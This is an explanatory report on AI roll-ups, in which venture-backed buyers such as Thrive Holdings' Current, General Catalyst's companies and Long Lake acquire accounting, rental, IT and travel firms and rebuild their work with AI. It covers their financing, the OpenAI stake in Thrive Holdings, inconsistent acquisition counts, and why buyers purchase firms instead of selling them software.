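# AI roll-ups: investors who buy service firms and rebuild their work with AI

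## What is an AI roll-up?

An AI roll-up is a company that buys many small service firms in one industry, keeps their clients, and moves much of the firms' work onto its own AI system. *Buy the Firm, Then Rebuild It With AI*, published by the business news site PYMNTS on 4 August 2026, describes three such buyers. Current, of Tampa, Florida, buys local accounting firms and has begun to prepare their clients' tax returns with AI. Dwelly, a London startup, buys British rental agencies and handles their tenant screening, rent collection and maintenance on one AI platform. Crescendo, which in 2024 bought a company that answers customer-service requests for other businesses, now charges clients for each request it resolves instead of for its agents' hours.

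AI roll-ups provide long-established services. When Dwelly buys a letting agency, for example, the agency still works for its landlords, but if the plan works, its staff do much less of the routine work.

### Roll-ups and the companies inside them

In an ordinary roll-up, a buyer picks a trade with many small competitors, acquires a number of them and runs them together, so that twenty firms can share one payroll department. The Information, a technology news site, described venture capital firms using this method in call center support, accounting and property management, and adding AI software to take over some of the work. Here, such a company counts as an AI roll-up if the buyer expects most of its gain to come from the AI. This definition is hard to apply because outsiders can judge a buyer's expectations only from what its managers say and what they spend money on.

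Current is a platform company, the operating company within a roll-up that buys and runs the small firms. Its owner, Thrive Holdings, is a holding company, which owns other companies and can keep them indefinitely. The law firm that advised on its creation called it "a permanent capital vehicle" in *Kirkland Advises Thrive Capital on Formation of Thrive Holdings* (2025). Current's partner firms, such as Accuity in Honolulu, are below it in the structure and keep their names, local managers and part of their own shares. Some of them also buy other firms.

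Private equity and venture capital funds usually supply the money for these deals. Private equity funds buy whole companies, or control of them, often partly with borrowed money, and usually sell after some years. In June 2026 the private equity firm KKR was buying a majority stake in Crowe, one of the larger US accounting firms, for $2.5 billion to $3 billion, including $1 billion of debt, according to CPA Trendlines' *CPA PE Deal Tracker™* (2026). Venture capital funds buy minority stakes in young companies and hope that a few will grow very fast. In AI roll-ups, venture investors typically make the kind of purchase that private equity funds have made for years. Thrive Holdings, for example, came out of the venture capital firm Thrive Capital. The Information noted that, unlike private equity funds, the venture firms start the roll-up company themselves or back it before its business is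 proven.

### Profit, margin and price

Buyers and sellers of small firms usually measure profit by EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization). This is what a firm earns from its operations before it pays lenders and taxes, and before its accountants write down the value of equipment and past purchases.

A hypothetical tax practice has revenue of $2 million a year. It spends $1.2 million on the people who prepare the returns, which is the direct cost of the service, and $550,000 on rent, software and office staff. That leaves an EBITDA of $250,000, so its EBITDA margin (EBITDA divided by revenue) is 12.5%. Its gross margin, calculated after subtracting only the direct cost, is 40%. The practice can look barely or comfortably profitable depending on which margin its owner quotes, so one company's gross margin can't meaningfully be compared with another's EBITDA margin.

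A multiple is the price of a company divided by its yearly EBITDA. If a buyer pays $2 million for the practice, the multiple is 8. Fortune (2025) gave similar numbers for the accounting firms and call centers that AI roll-ups look for. These businesses sell for about one year's revenue and have an EBITDA margin of 10% to 15%, which makes the multiple roughly 7 to 10.

Larger companies often sell at higher multiples than small ones. Suppose the buyer acquires ten such practices for $20 million, and an investor then values the group at 12 times its combined EBITDA of $2.5 million. The group is now worth $30 million, even though the practices operate as they did before. This gain is called multiple arbitrage. Buyers also report growth, but a roll-up can double its total revenue in a year by buying more firms, so the useful figure is organic growth, the growth in revenue of firms it already owned.

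### How it is supposed to differ from an ordinary roll-up

According to PYMNTS, traditional acquirers buy small service businesses to cut costs or resell them quickly, while AI roll-ups buy them for their client relationships and then use AI to rebuild the work the businesses do for those clients. When Steve Stagner, the chief executive of Current, announced the company's new name, he said that "the roll-up playbook is often cost extraction on a deadline." Current says its own holding period is "effectively forever."

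A fund that must sell in a few years has little reason to pay for software that will take most of those years to build, while a permanent owner can wait. However, in a digest of foreign press reports, *矽谷創投擁抱「AI滾動式收購」 改造傳統產業顛覆華爾街* (2026), the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 put the likely return on operating companies held for the long term at 100% to 200%, compared with the tenfold or more that venture funds traditionally promise. It also reported that cash from the acquired firms goes into further purchases, whereas private equity relies on financial engineering, which means gains from debt and the structure of a deal.

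Fortune described the same strategy differently. In its account, investors planned to automate the work, cut headcount, raise EBITDA margins to 40% or more, and then sell the company at the multiples that software companies fetch. That is cost-cutting followed by resale, which PYMNTS said these buyers were not after. Both descriptions may be right about different buyers. Stagner also has a business reason to say "forever", because Current grows by persuading accountants to sell to it, and accountants who care about their staff would rather hear that than a plan to resell at software multiples. Current, which was called Crete Professionals Alliance until 2026, dates only from 2023, so its record is too short to test the promise.

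Current also does much of what any roll-up does. When Murphy, Miller & Baglieri, a New Jersey firm, joined in June 2026, the announcement listed new technology, central support in HR, finance, legal and IT, and delivery teams in India and the Philippines. Shared departments and cheaper labor abroad would raise profits without AI, so if a Current firm's margin rises, an outsider cannot tell how much of the increase came from the tax software.

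Private equity owners of accounting firms are also buying AI, which makes them harder to distinguish from AI roll-ups. UHY, an accounting firm with a major investment from Summit Partners, is acquiring smaller firms while putting new capital into AI, Lugo reported in *How accounting firm UHY is building a Big Four rival*. Technology costs were a major reason another firm, Cherry Bekaert, took private equity money, according to Bloomberg Government's *Private Equity-Fueled Shakeup Coming for Accounting Industry*. This older group of buyers is much larger. By the end of May 2026, CPA Trendlines had logged 473 acquired accounting firms since 2016, across about 72 platforms. The 48 purchases that PYMNTS attributed to Current equal about a tenth of that total.

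Some private equity firms have formed joint ventures with AI developers. TPG and Bain Capital have one with OpenAI called DeployCo, and Blackstone has one with Anthropic called Ode. Both ventures send engineers into client companies to rebuild how the work gets done, which sounds much like what happens at Current. But The Next Web's *Josh Kushner raised $2bn to buy the companies AI is coming for* pointed out that DeployCo and Ode bill clients for the work, while Thrive Holdings owns the firm and keeps any extra profit that results. They are therefore not roll-ups. UHY clearly is one, but whether it is an AI roll-up depends on how much of its gain its investors expect to come from the software, which outsiders can only guess.

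The fourth case PYMNTS added to its list only partly fits the definition. In May 2026, Long Lake Management agreed to buy American Express Global Business Travel for $6.3 billion. Long Lake has bought more than 30 businesses and plans to run the travel company on its own AI platform, so the deal fits the part of the definition about AI. It fits the part about small firms in one industry poorly, because the travel company had revenue of $2.7 billion in 2025 and Long Lake's other purchases include companies in community management and construction.

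### Crete and Current are the same company

PYMNTS mistakenly described Crete Professionals Alliance as "a separate Thrive-backed platform" with a related pilot of its own, which affects how PYMNTS's accounting case should be read. Crete is the same company as Current. It changed its name on 2 June 2026, two months before the PYMNTS report, and the trade press covered the change at the time, including Inside Public Accounting in *Current Rebrands From Crete Professionals Alliance*.

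Two reports describe the same pilot in a single tax season, and both come from companies with a stake in the result. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026), written by OpenAI and Thrive Holdings engineers, described the pilot in late May under the company's old name. It reported 7,000 tax returns, accuracy of up to 97%, and about a third off preparation time. A week later Current announced 7,000 returns, accuracy of up to 98%, and a 31% cut in preparation time. A reader of PYMNTS would mistake these for two trials at two companies, with the second confirming the first.

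PYMNTS reported that Crete had revenue of more than $300 million, but that figure appears to be out of date. Hu (2025), in *Thrive-backed accounting firm Crete to spend $500 million in AI roll-up*, reported the same amount for Reuters in June 2025, when Crete had acquired 20 firms. By the time the company was renamed, its revenue was above $500 million.

### How many firms does Current have?

Published counts of the firms in Crete Professionals Alliance, later renamed Current, rise, fall and rise again. *Hawaii-Based Accounting Firm Accuity Joins Crete* (Bramwell, 2025) reports that Accuity became the 30th member in November 2025. In March 2026, when the company announced that a Minnesota firm called BFJ had joined, it put the total at more than 40. In June, under the name Current, it reported having "almost 30 independent accounting firms". *Thrive Holdings Raises $2 Billion to Buy and Rewire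 Services Firms*, published by PYMNTS in July, reports that Current had acquired 48 firms, and The Next Web put the number at more than 50 in August.

Current probably didn't lose a dozen firms in the spring and gain twenty in the summer. In June it reported more than 2,000 employees at its almost 30 firms, or about 70 each. Twenty more firms of that size would have added well over a thousand people, yet the August figure was still "over 2,000 professionals". It seems more likely that some counts include only partner firms that still run under their own name, while others include every firm bought along the way. The August totals for Thrive Holdings fit this reading, since the "more than 70 businesses" it owns are made up of more than 50 accounting firms and around 20 computer-support companies.

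Purchases by the partner firms would produce such a gap, since a firm that a partner absorbs counts as an acquisition but not as a new partner. Several are on record. Carbonaro, on Maui, joined Accuity in June 2026 (Maui Now, *Carbonaro CPAs & Management Group joins Accuity*, 2026). Another partner, Bowers in upstate New York, was due to merge with Sciarabba Walker on 1 July, according to the summary site BriefGlance (*Bowers Advisors Expands Crete Professionals Alliance's Upstate New York Footprint*). BFJ's founding partner also expected to grow through acquisitions. Accuity bought a second Honolulu firm, KKDLY, in September (Bramwell, *Accuity Adds KKDLY in Hawaii*, 2026), too late to affect the summer's counts.

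The explanation is sound in principle, but the known cases are too few to account for the gap. The totals of almost 30 and 48 differ by some 18 firms or more, and Carbonaro and Sciarabba Walker account for at most two of them. Other things may have raised the higher total. Crete bought single practices as well as whole firms, including the research tax credit business of the consultancy Think Advisors. Many partner firms also consist of two legal companies under one brand. In this arrangement, which US accountants call an alternative practice structure, the accountants own the audit company and investors can own the tax and advisory company. No published source reconciles the totals, so it is unknown whether anyone counted these practices and companies separately. The figures for mid-2026 best fit about 30 partner firms assembled from about 50 purchases.

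### How many companies are doing this?

The only worldwide count comes from the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily (星島日報), which reported in *AI公司盯上傳統生意* on 18 November 2026 that 32 AI companies had bought or directly run traditional service businesses. Nine were in accounting and tax, five in legal services, and three each in insurance, customer service and property management, leaving nine in other trades. The newspaper called the tally incomplete and named no study or author for it. The only research it cited, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, compares how much businesses spend on services and on software.

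The number also includes some companies that are not roll-ups, because "bought or directly run" covers AI companies that opened a law or accounting practice from scratch. It surely misses some buyers too. The venture capital firm General Catalyst alone had helped found about a dozen by June 2026, according to 商傳媒, and new deals continue. In early December, the AI company Manifest bought a New York immigration law firm for about $5 million, mostly in shares, according to *AI法律初创收购律所 开启硅谷律所整合新浪潮* (2026) on the Chinese finance site 中财网.

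The evidence supports little more precision than "a few dozen" companies, and the number of firms each has bought varies widely. Current and Long Lake have each made at least 30 purchases. Numica, another buyer of accounting firms, had made seven by November 2026 (Gioino, 2026, *Meet the AI company retiring your CPA*). PYMNTS named only one acquisition by Crescendo, and Manifest's law firm may be the first of many or the only one.

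## Who is buying, and with whose money?

Two US venture capital firms, Thrive Capital and General Catalyst, back most of the AI roll-ups described so far. Thrive Capital put its purchases under one holding company, Thrive Holdings. General Catalyst finances separate companies that each do their own buying. Small startups, listed holding companies and private equity firms are also buying. These buyers have different deadlines for returning money to their investors, which affects what they can promise an accountant or letting agent who is thinking of selling.

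### Thrive Holdings

Joshua Kushner, the founder of Thrive Capital, set up Thrive Holdings in the spring of 2025. Its first $1 billion or so came from institutions that had already invested in Thrive Capital's funds. In August 2026, Thrive Holdings announced more than $2 billion of new money, in a round led by the Japanese technology investor SoftBank and two US investment firms, D1 Capital Partners and Altimeter Capital. The Next Web reported that this was the first outside money Thrive Holdings had taken. The round valued the company at $12 billion.

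At a $12 billion valuation, $2 billion buys between 14% and 17% of Thrive Holdings, depending on whether the valuation includes the new money. Investors have put in a little over $3 billion in total, so about three-quarters of the valuation is value that the company has added since 2025 or that the new investors expect it to add. Because the company is private, it doesn't have to publish accounts that would show how much of that value it has already added.

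Thrive Holdings typically buys a controlling stake in a company that has itself bought smaller service businesses, according to PYMNTS. Its accounting platform, Current, is older than Thrive Holdings. In May 2024, when Current was still called Crete, Thrive Capital and another venture firm, Bessemer Venture Partners, led an investment of undisclosed size in it (Bramwell, 2024, *Crete Secures Funding to Bring Aboard New Partner Firms, Grow Tech Capabilities*). A year later, Crete's executives told Hu that the company planned to spend more than $500 million on accounting firms within two years.

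The second platform, Shield Technology Partners, buys stakes in managed service providers, firms that run other companies' computer systems and help desks for a fee. Thrive Holdings started it in June 2025 with $100 million and four firms: ClearFuze Networks, Delval Technology Solutions, IronOrbit and OneNet Global. Briefly's *OpenAI takes stake in Thrive Holdings, which invested in it* repeats these details from the launch statement. In February 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Thrive Holdings Makes a $100 Million Bet on AI for IT Help* reported that Thrive Holdings was putting $100 million into Shield. That may be the same money or a second payment.

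Crete's buying plan and Shield would use up $600 million to $700 million of Thrive Holdings' first $1 billion if Thrive paid for both itself. This may explain why Thrive went to outside investors after only a year. Part of the new money will also pay for a third platform, which The Next Web linked to permits.

The new investors are outsiders to Thrive Capital but are heavily invested in AI. SoftBank has committed more than $64 billion to OpenAI, and D1 and Altimeter have backed both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to PYMNTS. Their other holdings could gain value if ordinary businesses seem to be adopting AI quickly, so they are not quite neutral judges of whether Thrive Holdings is worth $12 billion. But they put in cash they could lose, so the valuation is more informative than one Thrive Holdings had calculated for itself.

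### OpenAI's stake in Thrive Holdings

OpenAI became a part-owner of Thrive Holdings in December 2025 without paying cash. OpenAI (2025) promised to place research, product and engineering teams inside Thrive Holdings' companies, starting with accounting and IT services, where much of the work is high-volume and follows rules. It received shares in return. Bellan (2025) noted in *OpenAI’s investment into Thrive Holdings is its latest circular deal* that neither company disclosed the terms. At Thrive Holdings' August 2026 valuation, each 1% of the company would be worth $120 million, so even a small stake would be generous pay for a team of engineers.

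An unnamed source in ARY News' *OpenAI acquires stake in investor Thrive Holdings* (2025) expected OpenAI's stake to grow if the companies do well. That article calls for some caution because it also wrongly reported that OpenAI was buying all of Thrive Holdings. Another source told the Financial Times that OpenAI might receive payouts from Thrive Holdings' future returns (TechYes' *OpenAI just made another circular deal*).

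Thrive Holdings wanted researchers because "off-the-shelf" AI tools fell short on the complex, specialized tasks in its firms, according to Anuj Mehndiratta, the Thrive Capital partner who oversees it (Lamba and Hu, 2025, *OpenAI takes stake in Thrive Holdings in latest enterprise AI push*). The joint work relies on a training method called reinforcement learning. In this case, experts in the field give feedback on a model's work, and the developers use it to improve the model.

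Thrive Holdings owns the products and intellectual property from this work and can still use other developers' models. OpenAI gets the shares and learns how its models perform in real businesses, which can inform its wider research. In OpenAI's announcement, Kushner said that the acquired businesses bring "real-world data that can help improve models." The arrangement seems to favor Thrive Holdings, because a rival accounting group presumably can't buy the same tax software from OpenAI. But OpenAI's researchers will keep any general lessons they learn, and those could improve models that every rival can buy.

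Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Takes Stake in Thrive Holdings, Adding to Circular Deals* (2025) called the deal circular because Thrive Capital, which created Thrive Holdings, owns part of OpenAI, and OpenAI now owns part of Thrive Holdings. In many circular deals, an AI company's investor or supplier is also its customer, so some of the money invested comes back as sales and makes demand look stronger than it is. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company was receiving equity for its team's expertise, not investing in Thrive Holdings, according to iTiger's *OpenAI's Equity Stake in Thrive Holdings Sparks Debate Over Circular Transactions*.

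This answer addresses the cash, since OpenAI made no payment that could come back to it as revenue, but not the companies' shared interest in good news. If Current's tax software appears to work, Thrive Holdings becomes easier to finance, OpenAI's shares in it gain value, and OpenAI has a success to show other customers. The main account of the tax pilot came from engineers at these two companies, and Boris Power, OpenAI's head of applied research, also holds a joint role at Thrive Holdings. Mehndiratta regards the arrangement as a strength because ownership gives OpenAI a reason to build the best product. That is plausible, but the same incentive makes independent testing more important.

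Thrive Capital is selling part of its OpenAI stake, according to The Next Web's *Thrive Capital’s first investor letter*.

### General Catalyst and its companies

General Catalyst has set aside $1.5 billion for a program it calls the Creation Strategy. Marc Bhargava, who runs the program, described it in Sourcery's *Inside General Catalyst’s $1.5B AI Roll-Up Engine*. His team reviewed 70 categories of services and chose the ten where it expected AI to have the most immediate effect. General Catalyst then helps start an AI company in a chosen category, waits for evidence that its software can automate the work, and only then pays for acquisitions. Crete bought firms first, and already owned 20 accounting firms half a year before OpenAI agreed to send researchers.

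Building the software before buying firms should lower the risk of owning fifty firms whose work turns out to be hard to automate. But other buyers can acquire the best firms while the software is being developed. It is also unclear how well a tool that works in a trial will handle the old files and habits of a firm its makers have never seen.

Sourcery reported that General Catalyst invests $100 million to $150 million, apparently in each company. At that rate, $1.5 billion would cover 10 to 15 companies, which fits both the ten chosen industries and the dozen or so companies that General Catalyst had helped found by June 2026. However, General Catalyst's *The Future of Services* (2025) claimed that the firm had committed "billions of dollars" to the approach. The larger figure may include money from outside the program. Both totals come from General Catalyst, which competes with other venture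 firms for founders and has reasons to want to look like the biggest backer.

The 2025 document described the five companies below and what they had bought, but not how much each had raised. The companies made these purchases in or before August 2025 unless the table gives a later date.

| Company | Industry | Firms bought |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Customer service | PartnerHero, a call center company with 200 business customers |
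| Dwelly | Rental agencies in the UK | Six agencies |
| Eudia | Legal services | Johnson Hana, in July 2025, with a legal staff of more than 300 |
| Titan | IT support | RFA, which serves financial firms |
| Long Lake | Community management, business services, infrastructure services and, since 2026, business travel | 18 businesses by August 2025, more than 30 by May 2026, then American Express Global Business Travel |

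By the summer of 2025, only Dwelly and Long Lake had bought more than a handful of firms. General Catalyst named one purchase each for Crescendo, Eudia and Titan, and these purchases seem to have mainly provided customers and trained staff for software the startups already had. Eudia, for example, sells companies legal work such as contract analysis by subscription. Its software does part of the work, and staff from Johnson Hana, a firm it bought, do the rest. The term "roll-up" describes General Catalyst's plans for these three companies better than what they had done so far.

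### Long Lake and American Express Global Business Travel

Long Lake, founded in 2023, has made the largest purchase by any of these buyers. It bought American Express Global Business Travel (Amex GBT), which arranges business trips for companies. Shareholders approved the sale on 3 August, and TourMaG's *Amex GBT rachetée par Long Lake, spécialisée dans l'IA* reported on 1 October that the deal had closed and that Amex GBT was leaving the New York Stock Exchange. Long Lake paid $9.50 a share in cash. This was 60.2% above the last closing price before the announcement, according to Financier Worldwide's *Long Lake agrees $6.3bn take-private acquisition of Amex GBT* (2026).

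The $6.3 billion price is more than twice everything Thrive Holdings has raised and over four times General Catalyst's $1.5 billion. Long Lake raised part of it as equity from its existing investors and Koch Equity Development, the investment arm of the industrial group Koch, and borrowed the rest. *Long Lake Management Acquires American Express Global Business Travel for $6.3 Billion* (Miller, 2026) puts the debt at about $2.5 billion, arranged by JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citi and MUFG. TourMaG confirmed that Long Lake borrowed but gave no amount, so the only source for the $2.5 billion figure is Miller's short article on an investing website.

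The $6.3 billion probably includes debts that Amex GBT already had. American Express (2026) expected about $1.5 billion for its stake of roughly 30%, which implies a price of around $5 billion for all the shares. Some of the new borrowing may therefore have replaced old loans. Even so, each percentage point of interest on $2.5 billion costs $25 million a year, and Amex GBT's net profit in 2025 was $111 million. Centre for Aviation's *Long Lake to acquire American Express Global Business Travel* also put its revenue growth that year at 12%. Part of that growth came from buying a competitor, CWT, for $540 million in September 2025.

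The two sides had personal ties. Kenneth Chenault, a former chief executive of American Express, later became chairman of General Catalyst, and *How Ken Chenault Became Travel’s Most Consequential Non-Operator* (Ali, 2026) identified him as a link between the deal and several other large travel businesses. A special committee of independent directors at Amex GBT unanimously recommended the sale before the board approved it, a usual safeguard when a large shareholder may have interests of its own. Five days after TourMaG's report, Amex GBT named Drew Crawley chief executive. His predecessor, Paul Abbott, joined Long Lake as an operating partner, according to La Tribune de l'Hôtellerie's *Drew Crawley nommé CEO d'Amex GBT, Paul Abbott rejoint Long Lake* (2026).

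Long Lake's investors overlap with those of Thrive Holdings. TourMaG named General Catalyst, Alpha Wave, Elad Gil, D1 and Thrive among Long Lake's backers. D1 has thus invested in both groups, and Thrive has money in the largest company of its main competitor. The sector has fewer independent sources of money than the number of buyers suggests, and the investments by well-known investors are not all separate judgments that the strategy works.

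### Small buyers and listed holding companies

A buyer can also start with relatively little money. Numica has raised $21 million in equity and debt. Spending all of it on its seven accounting firms, with nothing left for software, would average $3 million a firm. Small buyers can use less cash by paying sellers partly in the buyer's own shares, as Manifest did with its New York law firm. The seller then takes on much of the startup's risk, since the shares could become worthless.

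AIAI Holdings looks for much larger businesses, founder-owned and with at least $10 million of EBITDA a year, 40 times that of the hypothetical tax practice in the first section. It went public in 2026 with six companies and describes itself as an AI-enhanced version of Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's conglomerate, according to Mergers & Acquisitions' *A New Kind of Serial Acquirer* (2026). It offers founders permanent ownership and uses AI to improve operations. The comparison suggests that its businesses are unrelated, which would make AIAI more a holding company with an interest in AI than a roll-up of one industry.

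A stock market listing lets a permanent owner keep its businesses even when shareholders want their money back, because they can sell their shares to someone else on any trading day. PYMNTS reported that several AI roll-ups follow the model of Constellation Software, a listed Canadian company that has bought and kept hundreds of small software firms. Bending Spoons, a Milan company that buys established digital brands such as AOL and Vimeo and overhauls them with AI and leaner operations, listed on the Nasdaq in the summer of 2026. Its market value briefly passed $25 billion. This shows that public investors will pay for a buy-and-hold strategy, but it is weak evidence about accounting firms because Bending Spoons buys digital products.

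### Private equity firms that add AI

Smith + Howard, an accounting firm backed by TPG, is in a similar position to UHY. It grew partly by buying smaller firms and has been preparing more acquisitions. It is also exploring how AI could do some of its basic work, according to The Information's *Inside a TPG-Backed Accounting Firm’s Plans for AI and More Acquisitions*.

"Exploring" is much less than what Current or Crescendo claim to do. But TPG, an investor in Smith + Howard, is also one of the private equity firms in DeployCo, the joint venture with OpenAI. If good tax software becomes available to any firm, a private equity owner could buy what Thrive Holdings spent a year developing. The advantage of an AI roll-up would then depend on how much better its own software is than the best product on sale.

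Accounting firms without an outside investor have fewer ways to fund growth. Most have paid nearly all their profits to partners and kept little capital, an adviser named Whitman told the Journal of Accountancy. They have traditionally used bank loans to cover short gaps in cash, though more now seem willing to borrow for longer. Whitman also expected investors' money to raise the price of acquisitions. That would help partners who want to sell and hurt independent firms that hope to grow by buying other firms. AI roll-ups would also pay more for the firms they buy, and Thrive Holdings' $2 billion adds to the upward pressure on prices.

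### How long they hold, how much they borrow and what sellers keep

Private equity funds usually sell a business within three to five years because they must return their investors' money. This figure comes from Never Enough's *Why I Built an Alternative to Private Equity*, whose writer owns a holding company that tries to buy from the same sellers, but it matches how these funds generally work. Venture capital funds usually last about ten years. General Catalyst describes its money as patient and mentions an eventual public offering for some of its companies. Long Lake calls itself a long-term holding company, according to California Insider's *American Express Global Business Travel Going Private in $6.3 Billion Deal*. Long Lake may well keep its businesses, but venture investors will still want to sell their shares in it.

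Thrive Holdings has the firmest basis for promising to keep the companies it buys. Kushner said it aims to "hold them in perpetuity" (Sourcery's *Josh Kushner on Building Thrive*). Its permanent capital lets it keep Current forever but does not oblige it to. SoftBank, D1 and Altimeter presumably expect to cash out someday. A public listing would let them do so without breaking up the group. In April 2026, Axios' *Joshua Kushner's Thrive moves into pro sports investing* put Thrive on the same watchlist for public offerings as General Catalyst.

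The groups differ less in their use of debt than their descriptions of themselves suggest. General Catalyst contrasts its approach with leveraged buyouts, purchases made largely with borrowed money, which it says "rely on financial engineering." But if Miller's figure is right, debt financed about 40% of Long Lake's purchase of Amex GBT. The share is 33% to 40% in KKR's purchase of a stake in the accounting firm Crowe, a typical private equity deal.

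Borrowing at this level magnifies gains and losses. Suppose a buyer borrows $40 million to buy a $100 million company. If the company's value rises by 20%, the buyer's own $60 million becomes $80 million, a gain of a third, and a 20% fall would lose the buyer a third. The buyer also owes interest while engineers are still building the software, so a delay costs more than it would without debt. Less is known about borrowing at Thrive Holdings. PYMNTS's account of its financing covers only investors' money, but Current and Shield could still borrow themselves.

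The stake sellers keep depends more on the type of firm than on the type of buyer. Amex GBT's public shareholders got cash and kept no stake. In accounting, where clients may leave if their accountant does, buyers have good reason to keep the partners invested. Crete bought majority stakes in firms' non-audit businesses and left the founders with minority stakes, according to BriefGlance's *Think Advisors Joins Crete Alliance in a Landmark Deal for Tax Services*. KKR is also buying only a majority of Crowe.

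A minority share is worth most to a founder who can eventually sell it. If the founder of the tax practice bought for $2 million, or 8 times its EBITDA, keeps 30%, that share is worth $600,000. If a private equity fund resells the practice five years later at 12 times the same EBITDA, the founder receives $900,000 in cash for the share, ignoring debt. A permanent owner does not resell the practice, so the founder receives a share of each year's profits, if the owner pays them out, and needs someone to buy the 30% on retiring. The most likely buyer is the roll-up, so a founder who chooses a permanent owner should care a great deal about how the contract sets that price.

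## Why buy a firm instead of selling it software or starting a rival?

A company that has built software for preparing tax returns can sell it to accounting firms, open its own accounting firm, or buy existing firms and move their work onto the software. *The Vertical AI Playbook* (Harrison and Segal, 2025) compares these three routes across several industries. Harrison and Segal wrote it for Contrary, a venture capital firm that has invested in Teamshares, which buys small businesses from retiring owners. Almost everyone else who has argued about which route to choose also runs or invests in a company that has already picked one.

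Accounting has startups taking all three approaches. Basis sells accounting firms AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Deduction prepares tax returns itself for a flat $499 a year, according to the business podcast Sales POP. Multiplier began by building software for tax firms, then decided to buy firms instead.

### What an owner can do that a vendor can't

A software vendor has to persuade its customers to change how they work. Vitucci, chief executive of the tax company Onshore, spent two years trying to sell automation to accounting firms, according to *Onshore CEO*, TeamDay's summary of an interview. Junior staff heard that the software would automate 80% of their work and expected to lose their jobs. Partners liked the promise of higher margins but billed by the hour, so faster work meant smaller bills. Vitucci now competes with accounting firms and has a reason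 to describe them as hopeless, but hourly billing does discourage faster work.

Metropolis, a Los Angeles company whose cameras read license plates and charge drivers automatically, had similar trouble selling to parking operators. Long leases and slow sales held it back, so in 2022 it bought an operator with about 600 garages. The next year it raised $1.7 billion to buy SP Plus, the largest operator in North America. Metropolis could then install its cameras without first persuading the operator, but the purchase was expensive. SP Plus cost $1.5 billion and had earned $31 million in its last full year.

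An owner's orders can still take a long time to carry out. An entrepreneur who bought the accounting firm Appletree told Hampton, a network for company founders, that upgrading the technology was much slower than expected and that "rolling up a bunch of firms is not ideal." Owners of accounting firms also have less authority than the argument implies. Partners who dislike an order may leave and take clients with them. In an alternative practice structure, investors don't own the audit company, so they can't simply order changes to its audits.

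An owner also keeps savings that a vendor would have to share. The hypothetical tax practice from the first section spends $1.2 million a year on the people who prepare returns. If AI cut that by 30%, the practice would save $360,000. A vendor that charged a third of the savings would collect $120,000, while an owner would keep the full $360,000, minus the cost of running the software. The owner keeps these savings only as long as the practice can maintain its fees. If competitors can get similar software, some will charge less, and part of the savings will go to clients.

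Competitors can probably get similar savings. Harrison and Segal reported that accounting firms using Basis saved up to 30% of their time, close to the 31% cut in preparation time that Current announced. Both figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the results, and they measure different work. But neither is evidence that a practice has to be sold to get the savings.

The strongest reason to buy a firm may be its clients. A CPA (certified public accountant) who sold a Virginia practice in 1995 told the Journal of Accountancy that a buyer immediately gets a track record, cash flow, trained employees and established clients. A startup has to build all of these while paying its engineers. Harrison and Segal said that a purchase can also save years where licenses are hard to get. Buying also helps where customers seldom switch. Landlords, for example, usually change property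 managers only when a lease comes up for renewal.

An owner can also see how staff correct the AI's drafts and use the corrections to improve the software. A startup that does accounting for clients can do the same, so this is a reason to run a firm but not necessarily to buy one.

### Why owners sell

Slava Orekoff, Numica's co-founder and chief executive, told Gioino that most of the owners he meets want to keep seeing clients but are tired of running a business and dealing with broken servers, billing problems and hiring. Numica takes over those jobs on the first day, and the owner can stay on part-time for up to four years.

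Hiring is hard across the accounting profession. Thomson Reuters, which sells tax software, reported in 2025 that nearly two-thirds of tax firms found recruiting difficult. US schools awarded 55,152 bachelor's and master's degrees in accounting in 2023–24, 6.6% fewer than a year earlier, according to the American Institute of CPAs. *Numica raises $21M to buy accounting firms from retiring US owners* (Stanciuc, 2026) repeats a 2023 Wall Street Journal report that more than 300,000 accountants and auditors had left their jobs over two years, a drop of 17%. These figures date from before AI could prepare many tax returns. If the software works as its makers hope, firms will need fewer graduates, and one of the pressures on owners to sell will ease.

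Orekoff also says that baby boomers who will retire within five to seven years own roughly half of the country's 87,000 small accounting firms. The total looks about right, although CPA Practice Advisor's *The Succession Crisis Reshaping Accounting* gave 87,000 as the number of US accounting firms of all sizes. The timing is also plausible, since the youngest baby boomers, born in 1964, turn 62 in 2026 and will be 67 to 69 five to seven years later.

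The claim that they own half the firms is harder to support, because Gioino attributed it only to Orekoff. CPA Practice Advisor put the share of CPAs heading for retirement at about 75%, and Sales POP put it at 55%, but both figures cover CPAs in general, many of whom own no practice. Orekoff's estimate could be right, but Orekoff gains when owners believe that many others are about to sell.

Numica doesn't need that estimate to be right. Even if only a quarter of the 87,000 owners retired over seven years, about 3,100 would retire each year, and Numica has bought seven firms since it launched in June 2025. Size is a more serious limit, because Numica wants practices with revenue of $700,000 to $5 million, and many retiring owners presumably run smaller ones.

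Other buyers want these practices too. Long Island Press (2025) reported that Diapoules & Feinstein, an accounting firm in Melville, New York, has been growing by taking in solo practitioners. Such deals often involve an earnout, in which part of the price depends on how the business does after the sale. A local firm can offer an earnout without using AI, and clients may find the change less strange than a sale to an AI roll-up.

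Retirement also helps buyers by making owners less likely to buy software. An owner who plans to leave in three years has little reason to pay for a new system and retrain the staff. Vitucci made the same complaint about senior partners at larger firms. A buyer can offer a retiring owner cash now and retrain the staff after the sale.

*Financial Engineer or Operator?* (Orekoff, 2026) suggests that owners judge such offers by asking which accounting tasks the AI actually does, how many clients each employee serves, and how long a purchased firm takes to move to the new system. The article divides buyers into those who profit from assembling firms and those who improve the work, a division that suits Numica. But its questions are good. One of them, whether a buyer merely licenses "general-purpose tools that your firm could buy itself," raises a doubt about buyers in general.

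### The case for starting a new firm

*Roll Up or Build?* (2026), from the venture firm Emergence Capital, argues that founders should build service firms from scratch. Emergence's *The AI Roll-Up Trap* credits the argument to Lotti Siniscalco, a general partner at the firm. Emergence has invested in new AI service companies, including Pace, which handles insurance operations. It is also a founding investor in OpenAI's joint venture DeployCo, so it stands to profit from two alternatives to the roll-up.

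Siniscalco's first objection is that a founder who buys a firm with 200 traditional accountants and adds 20 who work mainly with AI still has a traditional accounting firm, and that running it takes up the time of the executives and engineers who were supposed to change it. Emergence says staff who are comfortable with AI do three to ten times as much comparable work as other staff. By comparison, the 31% cut in preparation time at Current would let the same staff prepare about 45% more returns. This difference supports Siniscalco's objection, but Emergence's range is an impression from its own portfolio and covers several kinds of work.

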